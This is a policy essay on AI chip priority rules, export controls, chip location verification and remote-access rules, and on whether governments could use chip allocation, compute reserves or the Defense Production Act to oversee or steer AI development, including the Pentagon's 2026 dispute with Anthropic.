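Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the duty to report safety tests was taking effect in late January. That September, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order behind the duty on the first day of his new term (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026), so the duty lasted about a year.

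Section 705 remains in force, so a president could restore the duty without a new law. But the section expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Companies could also argue in court that a 1950 law on defense production does not cover routine reports about commercial AI models, and no court has ruled on that question.

The reporting duty applied no matter how a company had obtained its chips. That weakens the argument that priority rules are needed for oversight, because the government could demand the same information, and more, without changing who gets chips first.

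### Location checks and cloud customers

One newer tool for tracking chips after export is the Chip Security Act, part of the package that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the 2027 defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for detecting diversion for every covered chip sent abroad. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including inspections and location signals.

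Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometers away, and timings from several servers can narrow its location to a region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness, which is that anyone who extracts the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

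The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman objects to the inspections. The bill calls them "periodic," and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back for the day. Commerce could fix this by ordering surprise visits.

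The other tool covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. ByteDance could therefore rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that Nvidia could not sell to it. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that chips for a Chinese company's own data center need a license wherever the data center is, but Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

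The rule that took effect on November 19 partly closes this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That limit equals roughly 750 H200s, at about 16,000 TPP each. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

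The rule also requires chip sellers, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate who owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule came days after renewed attention to Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the buyer has American headquarters, in which case the seller must report the sale.

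Neither tool does much inside the United States. The Chip Security Act would cover chips sent to foreign countries, and the November rule applies to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries. A data center in Virginia that rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese company would therefore appear to fall outside both. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, could cover such a rental.

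### Following 100,000 accelerators from order to training run

Suppose the GAIN AI Act is in force, and an American cloud company orders 100,000 Blackwell-class chips for a data center in Virginia, planning to rent the whole cluster to an AI lab. The seller also wants to export a slower chip to China. Because the seller could not legally sell the Blackwells there, the cloud company's order gets its protection from the backlog test.

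The seller's records would show the quantity, price and delivery time, because only an order with those details counts toward a backlog. Commerce would not automatically receive these records. The seller would certify that it had no backlog, and Commerce would decide in its regulations what records the seller had to keep. Under the U.S. Senate text, sellers would not have to publish customers' names, prices or delivery schedules, but Commerce could still ask for them privately.

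If the chips arrived on time, the certificate would contain nothing about this customer. If they were late, the seller could not truthfully certify, and Commerce would learn that some American order was late but not necessarily whose. Unless officials asked for the underlying records, they would learn little from the certificate about who was building what.

Other rules would add a few details:

- The January 2026 rule requires the seller to report total US shipments of the chip it wants to export. This is one number for all American customers, and it covers the H200 or its equivalent, so these Blackwells would not be in it.
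- If the cloud company had "trusted" status under the GAIN AI Act, its yearly audit or attestation would have to cover the share of its computing power abroad. To check that share, an auditor would need the total for the company's whole fleet. This is probably the most useful figure for oversight that the act would have produced, but only companies that wanted the exemption would supply it.
- If the Pentagon had placed the order with a priority rating, the paperwork would identify the defense program and the delivery date. Suppliers must keep records of rated orders for three years.

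After the lab moves in, the government learns nothing more from any priority rule, not even the lab's name. It may not get the site's address either, because the seller could have shipped the chips to a company in Asia that builds servers. Twelve days into a training run, the lab could pass 10²⁶ operations, and California's law might then require it to publish safety information. The same would be true if the lab had bought its chips on the open market.

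The government asks far more about a Chinese buyer. To sell H200s to Tencent, Nvidia must describe to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how Tencent will screen its cloud customers and secure its buildings. Nvidia must also list any remote users from China and seven other places. If Tencent rents out the chips, Nvidia must verify that Tencent will not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees.

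Enforcing that promise inside China would be very difficult. Still, it is the only condition in any of these priority rules that concerns the models themselves, and it applies to foreign buyers but not to American companies with the same number of chips.

### Whether more American chips would mean more oversight

The best argument that priority rules make oversight easier is that they put more chips under one government's jurisdiction. American courts can enforce a subpoena in Virginia but not in Johor, Malaysia, and American inspectors don't need a foreign government's permission to visit a data center in the United States. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that does not exist yet, and governments can get that access most easily in their own country.

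The gain in oversight would be small, however. About 78% of new computing power already goes to the United States, and a priority rule would probably have added only 4 to 11 percentage points in 2026, depending on which countries it covered. Officials who can't see how that 78% is used would not learn much from the extra chips.

Priority rules could also take chips out of the tracking system by shifting them to the United States. An accelerator in Malaysia now needs a license or a report to Commerce, and the Chip Security Act would also require a way to verify its location. None of these requirements would apply to the same accelerator in Virginia. The government already has jurisdiction over domestic chips, so Congress could close this gap with a reporting rule, which is a reason to pass one along with any priority rule.

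Priority rules would probably also concentrate the chips among fewer, larger owners, since the biggest cloud companies are best placed to use a right of first refusal. Five of them already own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. A regulator could learn a lot from these five companies' customer lists, and large companies have compliance departments that can produce them. Without the lists, a regulator relying on a register of chip owners would attribute OpenAI's training runs to Microsoft, which owns many of the chips OpenAI uses.

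Concentration can also hinder oversight, because a government that depends on five companies for military and civilian computing will hesitate to shut any of them down. Reserving a share of chips for startups and universities would instead spread them among many small owners. This matters little for oversight of the largest training runs as long as those runs need one large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to train across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Officials would then have to watch much smaller owners.

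### What the new records would be worth

A chip seller's order book shows future deliveries, unlike satellite images and customs data. Companies reserve chips up to two years ahead, so officials with access to the order book could see in 2026 which companies will have the largest clusters in 2028. Similar records were useful in wartime, when manufacturers' reports to the War Production Board revealed hoarded steel.

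A backlog test gives sellers a reason to turn customers away or quote late delivery dates. Their order books would then understate demand, and the delivery dates officials use to study future clusters would be chosen partly for legal reasons. Wartime manufacturers instead overstated demand in their reports by asking for too much. Companies would have less reason to distort records that don't affect anyone's place in the queue, such as the 2024 reports.

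Sellers also certify their own compliance, and outsiders can verify little even about licensed exports. For example, the count of H200s in Hong Kong is doubtful.

This problem has fairly good remedies. Independent laboratories already test the exported chips, though only to confirm their specifications. Officials could compare sellers' shipment figures with Taiwanese customs data, which should record most of the same chips. The GAIN AI Act would have added penalties for misrepresentation, and a seller that also reports to shareholders takes a considerable risk by giving the government different numbers. I would expect the totals to be roughly right and the explanations for delays to be much less reliable.

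### A license that officials can withhold

Priority rules give officials one real power, refusing export licenses, and it applies to companies that sell chips abroad rather than to labs that use them. If an American lab trained a dangerous model on its 100,000 chips, Commerce could refuse to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, but that would punish Nvidia and not the lab.

Withholding chips from a reckless buyer is the most direct way to use allocation for safety, but the GAIN AI Act's ban on choosing among American buyers would also have stopped officials from doing so. An allocation order under the Defense Production Act could in principle deny chips for a particular use, but a lab would keep the chips it already had. Sastry and colleagues discuss controls built into the hardware, such as limits on how many chips can work together, that could restrain a cluster after delivery. None of the priority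 rules includes such controls.

Officials can also come under pressure to grant licenses. A senior Commerce official reportedly had staff rush the H200 approvals. The government also earns money from these sales, and a 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold in one quarter would raise about $600 million. House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation of chip diversion involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

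Pressure can also push toward strictness. The November rule was strict, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This unusual credit suggests that other parts of the government did not want to leave the rule to BIS. A rule with fixed tests, like the GAIN AI Act's automatic denial for sellers without a certificate, would leave less room for pressure in either direction than case-by-case review. The AI OVERWATCH Act's 30-day notice to Congress would at least let lawmakers see hasty approvals.

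### When the overseer is also a customer

Defense ratings create a conflict within the government that domestic priority does not. The Pentagon would be moving its own orders to the front of the queue while other officials had to judge whether the same companies' models were safe. If it had already waited a year for a military AI system, it would not welcome a safety review that delayed the system further.

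BIS would be in a particularly awkward position because it runs both the priority-rating system and export licensing. It could be pressing Nvidia to deliver rated chips quickly while also deciding whether Nvidia's exports delay American customers and checking the records Nvidia submits on both. Political leaders also have reasons to favor speed. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

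Governments buy from companies they regulate. The US military, for example, buys aircraft from Boeing, and a separate civilian agency certifies Boeing's airliners. The arrangement works less well when the regulator answers to the customer, so an AI overseer would need some independence from both the Pentagon and Commerce. Being a customer can also help oversight, because a buyer can require inspections, test results and security measures in its contract. The Pentagon could probably get more information this way than a regulator could demand by law.

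Secrecy is harder to fix. Outsiders don't know whether any accelerator order carries a rating. The benchmarks for frontier models are classified, and the framework for using them is unpublished. Officials with clearances can still do their work, and the dashboard in the DPA Modernization Act would reveal some information about ratings. But if a growing share of computing power went to classified programs, outside researchers would find it harder to estimate how much each organization has. Public estimates are currently among the main sources available to anyone, including governments without large intelligence services.

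### Parts of the supply chain outside American control

TSMC knows how many accelerator dies it makes and for whom. An overseer who could count chips at the factory would not have to search for them later, which is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for hidden data centers. A priority rule that applies to Nvidia provides none of this information. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, which the GAIN AI Act expressly exempted, and all of Huawei's chips.

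Export controls reach further abroad than priority ratings. The November rule makes foreign foundries check certain chip designers before treating their products as uncontrolled. American export controls can also apply to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. TSMC has strong reasons to comply because it needs American tools and customers.

That cooperation could suffer under a rule that put Americans ahead of all foreign buyers. If Taiwanese and South Korean companies were losing chips to American data centers, their governments would have less reason to share the factory records that the arrangement depends on. A rule that put Americans ahead of only Chinese buyers would not create this problem.

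### Counting chips under an international agreement

Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI development could agree not to train models above some threshold, but each would need a way to check that the others complied. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips, either by sending inspectors to count them and installing cameras or by using location signals. Governments would then exclude sites too small to matter and require each remaining data center to account for how its chips' time was used.

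The 100,000-chip cluster has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million of them. To rule out a hidden run of that size that month, inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were doing for more than 44 million chip-hours, or 61% of the total. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, they would have to confirm about 96%. A violator could also spread a run over a year, and ruling out a 10²⁶ run would then require confirming about 97% of the year's chip-hours.

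Inspectors could confirm hours by rerunning samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, or by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart still think many agreements could be verified soon, given enough political will and physical access.

A domestic priority rule covering all exports would make oversight easier in one respect. Like export controls, it would concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part in verification, and the countries that lost chips would have less to inspect.

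But the remaining governments would have to trust each other, and the United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to most of the world's computing power. Defense priority would make this harder. If the country had 5 million Blackwell-class chips and closed only 2% of them to inspectors because they served classified programs, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations every 12 days. China would have no reason to accept an agreement with that exception, and Washington would not accept the same exception for China.

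Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a US national project to win control of advanced AI would bring an arms race and break international norms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, and the project they describe is much larger than a purchasing preference. Still, a rule that openly gave American labs first claim on the world's chips would look like a step toward such a project, and other governments might respond by hiding their own chips.

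I doubt that a priority over China alone would do much additional harm to trust. China has been banned from buying the best chips since 2022 and was building its own industry before that, although its output remains small. The bans also already give buyers there a reason to smuggle chips. A priority over all exports would be more damaging because it would affect Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, whose factories and equipment makers would be the natural places to start counting chips.

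The table compares the main kinds of mandate as Congress or the Commerce Department has written them. Drafters could add stronger reporting duties to any of them.

| Function | Right of first refusal (GAIN AI Act) | American-supply condition (January 2026 rule) | DPA priority rating | DPA allocation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Sellers' records of orders and delays; fleet totals for trusted companies; nothing on models | US shipments of the exported chip; remote users of Chinese buyers' chips; nothing on American users | Rated orders by defense program, mostly hidden from the public | Potentially users' stocks and plans, though users have reason to exaggerate their needs |
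| Allocation | Favors Americans as a group; officials can't choose among them | Limits China's share; sellers choose among Americans | Moves particular defense orders ahead | Lets officials set amounts by use, subject to strict legal findings |
| Enforcement | Commerce can refuse the seller's export license but has no hold on an American user | Same, with conditions on Chinese users that are hard to enforce in China | Courts can make a supplier fill the order; the rating does not limit what the buyer trains | Officials can cut off future chips but not switch off installed ones |

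## Could a government use chip priority to steer AI development?

A government could use chip priority to speed up or slow down particular AI developers, but it would find it much harder to make their models safer. Priority is valuable only during a shortage, and a lab can often avoid conditions attached to it by renting chips that somebody else bought. No American bill or rule on chip priority bases a buyer's place in the queue on how safe its models are. The closest real case is the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic to get fewer restrictions on how it could use the company's Claude models.

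### Reserving chips for safety and defensive work

As algorithms and hardware improve, people may eventually be able to do dangerous things with hardware that no government can sensibly monitor. Sastry and colleagues suggest building defenses first, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, on the large clusters that governments can influence. Governments could subsidize computing time for defenders, and might require developers who use that time to publish the defensive tools they build.

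A government could use chip priority to steer AI development on a small scale with little new legal power. An agency could buy the chips itself, and a cluster for protecting power grids from hackers might qualify for a priority rating as critical infrastructure. Permanently reserving a share of chips for private safety researchers would probably require a new law, because a set-aside order under the Defense Production Act holds capacity only for rated orders.

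Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists would rather give researchers money than chips. That is good advice when anyone with money can buy chips, but in a shortage, a small safety group with a grant may find that nobody will sell to it.

Labs could defeat the purpose of a chip reserve for safety research by reassigning their own chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 8,000 of them for safety research. It receives 10,000 reserved chips, moves its safety team onto them, and uses its own 8,000 for its next model. The lab has followed the rules, but safety research has gained only 2,000 chips, while the next model has gained 8,000. The reserve would then add to the race between labs.

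Officials could avoid this by giving the chips only to groups that don't build frontier models. Those groups would need some supervision and enough skilled people to use the chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that poorly supervised science funding can end up paying for unjustifiably risky research.

### Giving priority to labs that pass safety tests

Safety work uses computing power that a lab could otherwise use to make its models more capable. Chip priority could make up for that loss. In the milder shortage modeled earlier, buyers receive about 88% of the chips they order, so a lab that orders 100,000 gets about 88,000. If passing a safety test guaranteed the full order, the lab could use 12,000 chips for safety work and still have as many left as a rival that ordered the same number but skipped both the test and the safety work.

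This would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also send more chips to frontier AI. The five largest American labs use about 30% of the world's AI computing power. If they place a similar share of orders and all pass, other buyers would receive about 82% of what they ordered instead of 88%.

Priority ratings are a poor legal basis for steering AI development because they support particular defense programs. The Defense Production Act's allocation power fits better, because the president can use it "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defense. Controlling the civilian chip market would still require findings on scarcity and hardship, and a president would have to argue that safety tests serve national defense. Congress could avoid these legal problems by passing a new law.

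A lab that failed the test could rent chips from a cloud company that had ordered them in its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips that other companies own, so a rule that applied only to buyers would miss them. A lab could also submit one model for testing and train a different one on the chips, so officials would have to keep checking how the lab used its chips.

### Moving a developer down the line

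Officials could instead make a reckless developer wait for chips. If rivals' fleets grow as fast as chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, a lab that started with a fleet equal to theirs and received no new chips would have one about 63% as large after six months and 40% as large after a year.

A lab whose chip orders were delayed would still have its existing chips and could go on training models at today's scale. Delay is therefore more useful when officials are worried about a lab's next generation of models than when its current model is already dangerous.

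No priority rating puts an order last, so to restrict a particular AI lab's access to chips, officials would have to limit its share through an allocation order or rate enough of its competitors' orders to use up the supply. An order aimed at one company would also invite a constitutional challenge. The lab could still rent chips, merge with a company that had some, or place its orders through a partner.

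Competitors would receive the chips that the delayed lab lost. The race might become less dangerous if the most careless developer fell behind, but it would not slow down.

### Quotas and a government chip reserve

Sastry and colleagues consider a legal limit on how many AI chips companies may produce each year as a way to slow the whole field. They list several drawbacks. Prices would rise, hurting buyers who already struggle to afford chips. Chipmakers would probably earn less, so they would fight the quota and build fewer factories, and output might take years to recover after the quota ended. A quota also wouldn't let officials choose who got the chips.

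Their alternative is a "compute reserve," which would buy most or all of the newest chips at market value and resell them or rent out time on them. The operator might review the evidence on AI risks every six months. In one example, it decides that AI is advancing too fast for society to adapt, so it fills half of each order and holds back the remaining chips for at least another six months. It could recover some of the cost by using those chips for low-risk work.

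Holding back half of six months' American AI chip output in 2026 would mean buying the equivalent of about 1.7 million B300s, which would cost $69 billion at an assumed $40,000 each. The chips would also lose value as newer ones came out.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon could use the DPA to get the reserve "first in line." The current ban on using ratings to stockpile makes this doubtful. A reserve would almost certainly require a new law and a very large appropriation. It would also have to cover chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

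At least for a year or two, the US lead in hardware weakens the usual objection that slowing American labs would let China win the AI race. Half of Nvidia's 2026 output would still have about 13 times the computing power of everything Huawei makes this year. But Chinese labs can rent foreign chips, and a lead in hardware doesn't guarantee a lead in models. The reserve's operator would also have to limit exports, or foreign labs would buy the chips that American labs could not.

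### Pooling compute in one project

A government could go further and concentrate computing power in a single project. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced projects of trailing American labs and sell most of their computing power to the leading lab. The scenario is a forecast, so it is not evidence that a president would do this or that courts would allow it.

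Concentrating chips in one project could greatly increase its computing power. Giving OpenAI all the computing power that the five largest American labs used at the end of 2025 would have multiplied its supply by 3.5, about 16 months of growth at the current rate. A project that far ahead could stop to fix a problem, which labs in a close race may not feel able to do. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the chips are spread across many buildings and those designed by Google and Amazon need different software from Nvidia's.

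Giving one lab's future chip orders a priority rating would be the easiest step legally. The allocation power also covers "facilities," so a president might claim control over data centers already running. Forcing companies to hand over installed hardware would go far beyond any recent use of the power. Companies could sue or move work to data centers abroad, and they could lose their best researchers to foreign labs.

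Consolidation would end the race among American labs but probably intensify the one between countries. Barnett and Scher judge that a US national project would carry a low risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, since fewer groups would hold powerful models and one operator could apply safeguards. They judge the risks of war, authoritarian control, and humans losing control of AI to be high. They list how such a project would bring in the other AI developers as an unanswered question.

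An international project might avoid some of this. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI," named after the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. Rival countries could raise their contributions step by step, each checking that the others did the same. As the contributions grew, a member would find it harder to hide a second project of similar size. Members could also stop the work if one of them raised a safety concern. The project would need a treaty and would work only if members sent it a large share of their chips.

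### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

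On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop its partners from working with it. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The government did not dispute this account in court. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described a broader demand, that Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs.

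The difference matters legally. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separated two possible demands:

- **The same model without the contractual limits.** The government could say it wanted an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its limits were part of the product and that it sold nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.
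- **A retrained model.** This looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government demand one. It would also raise the question of whether training a model is protected speech.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

No court had to decide the question. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then.

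Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process, and misused one of the statutes. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the other statute, ruling that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

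The dispute was about a model, but chips would have given the Pentagon an easier legal route because accelerators are standard products, so the government would not need to compel anyone to make something new. It could offer a lab an earlier place in the queue for chips in return for dropping its restrictions. Several other labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. A reward in chips would have increased the pressure on Anthropic.

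### Favoritism, bad judgment and control over models

Critics of the DPA already worry about political favoritism. Roll Call reported in October, shortly before the midterm elections, that the administration was steering DPA money to energy projects that Republicans backed. That alone doesn't prove favoritism, since any administration funds projects its party supports. The California ruling is stronger evidence because the judge found that officials had punished a company for its views, although the Washington court sided with the government in the related case.

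Officials could also judge safety badly. The California court found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions against Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. To rank labs by safety, officials would need much better evidence, and few agencies have the staff to produce it.

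Some officials and analysts worry instead that private companies could control how the military uses AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the Pentagon can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to restrict the supplier's other business.

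The largest worry is that whoever ran a compute reserve could decide which models anyone had enough chips to train. Sastry and colleagues call this a sweeping power that society rarely gives to policymakers, and they leave open whether granting it would ever be wise.

### Published criteria, time limits and outside review

Published criteria would help prevent favoritism, because a judge could check each decision against them, but they would help less with bad judgment. Labs would train their models to pass known tests, so officials would have to publish the standard but keep the test questions secret.

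A time limit would stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would have limited controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year. The president could have added up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. A committee later amended the bill, so the final limits could differ.

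A one-year limit is too long for chips. A lab that got no chips for the full 18 months would end up at about a quarter of its rivals' size. An order against one lab might also fall outside the limit, since it wouldn't control "general distribution." The six-month reviews that Sastry and colleagues imagine for a reserve would suit a fast-moving market better.

Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days. But in April the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. The California court's final ruling came six months after the designation. If a chip order had stayed in force that long, winning in court could not have restored the company's lost growth.

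Congress could set limits in advance on how officials use chip priority. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that using the Defense Production Act as a weapon against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for the law. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI. It could, for example, forbid officials from offering chips in return for weaker safety restrictions. An administration would object that this lets companies overrule the military, but Congress is better placed to settle that question than the office that sets chip priority.
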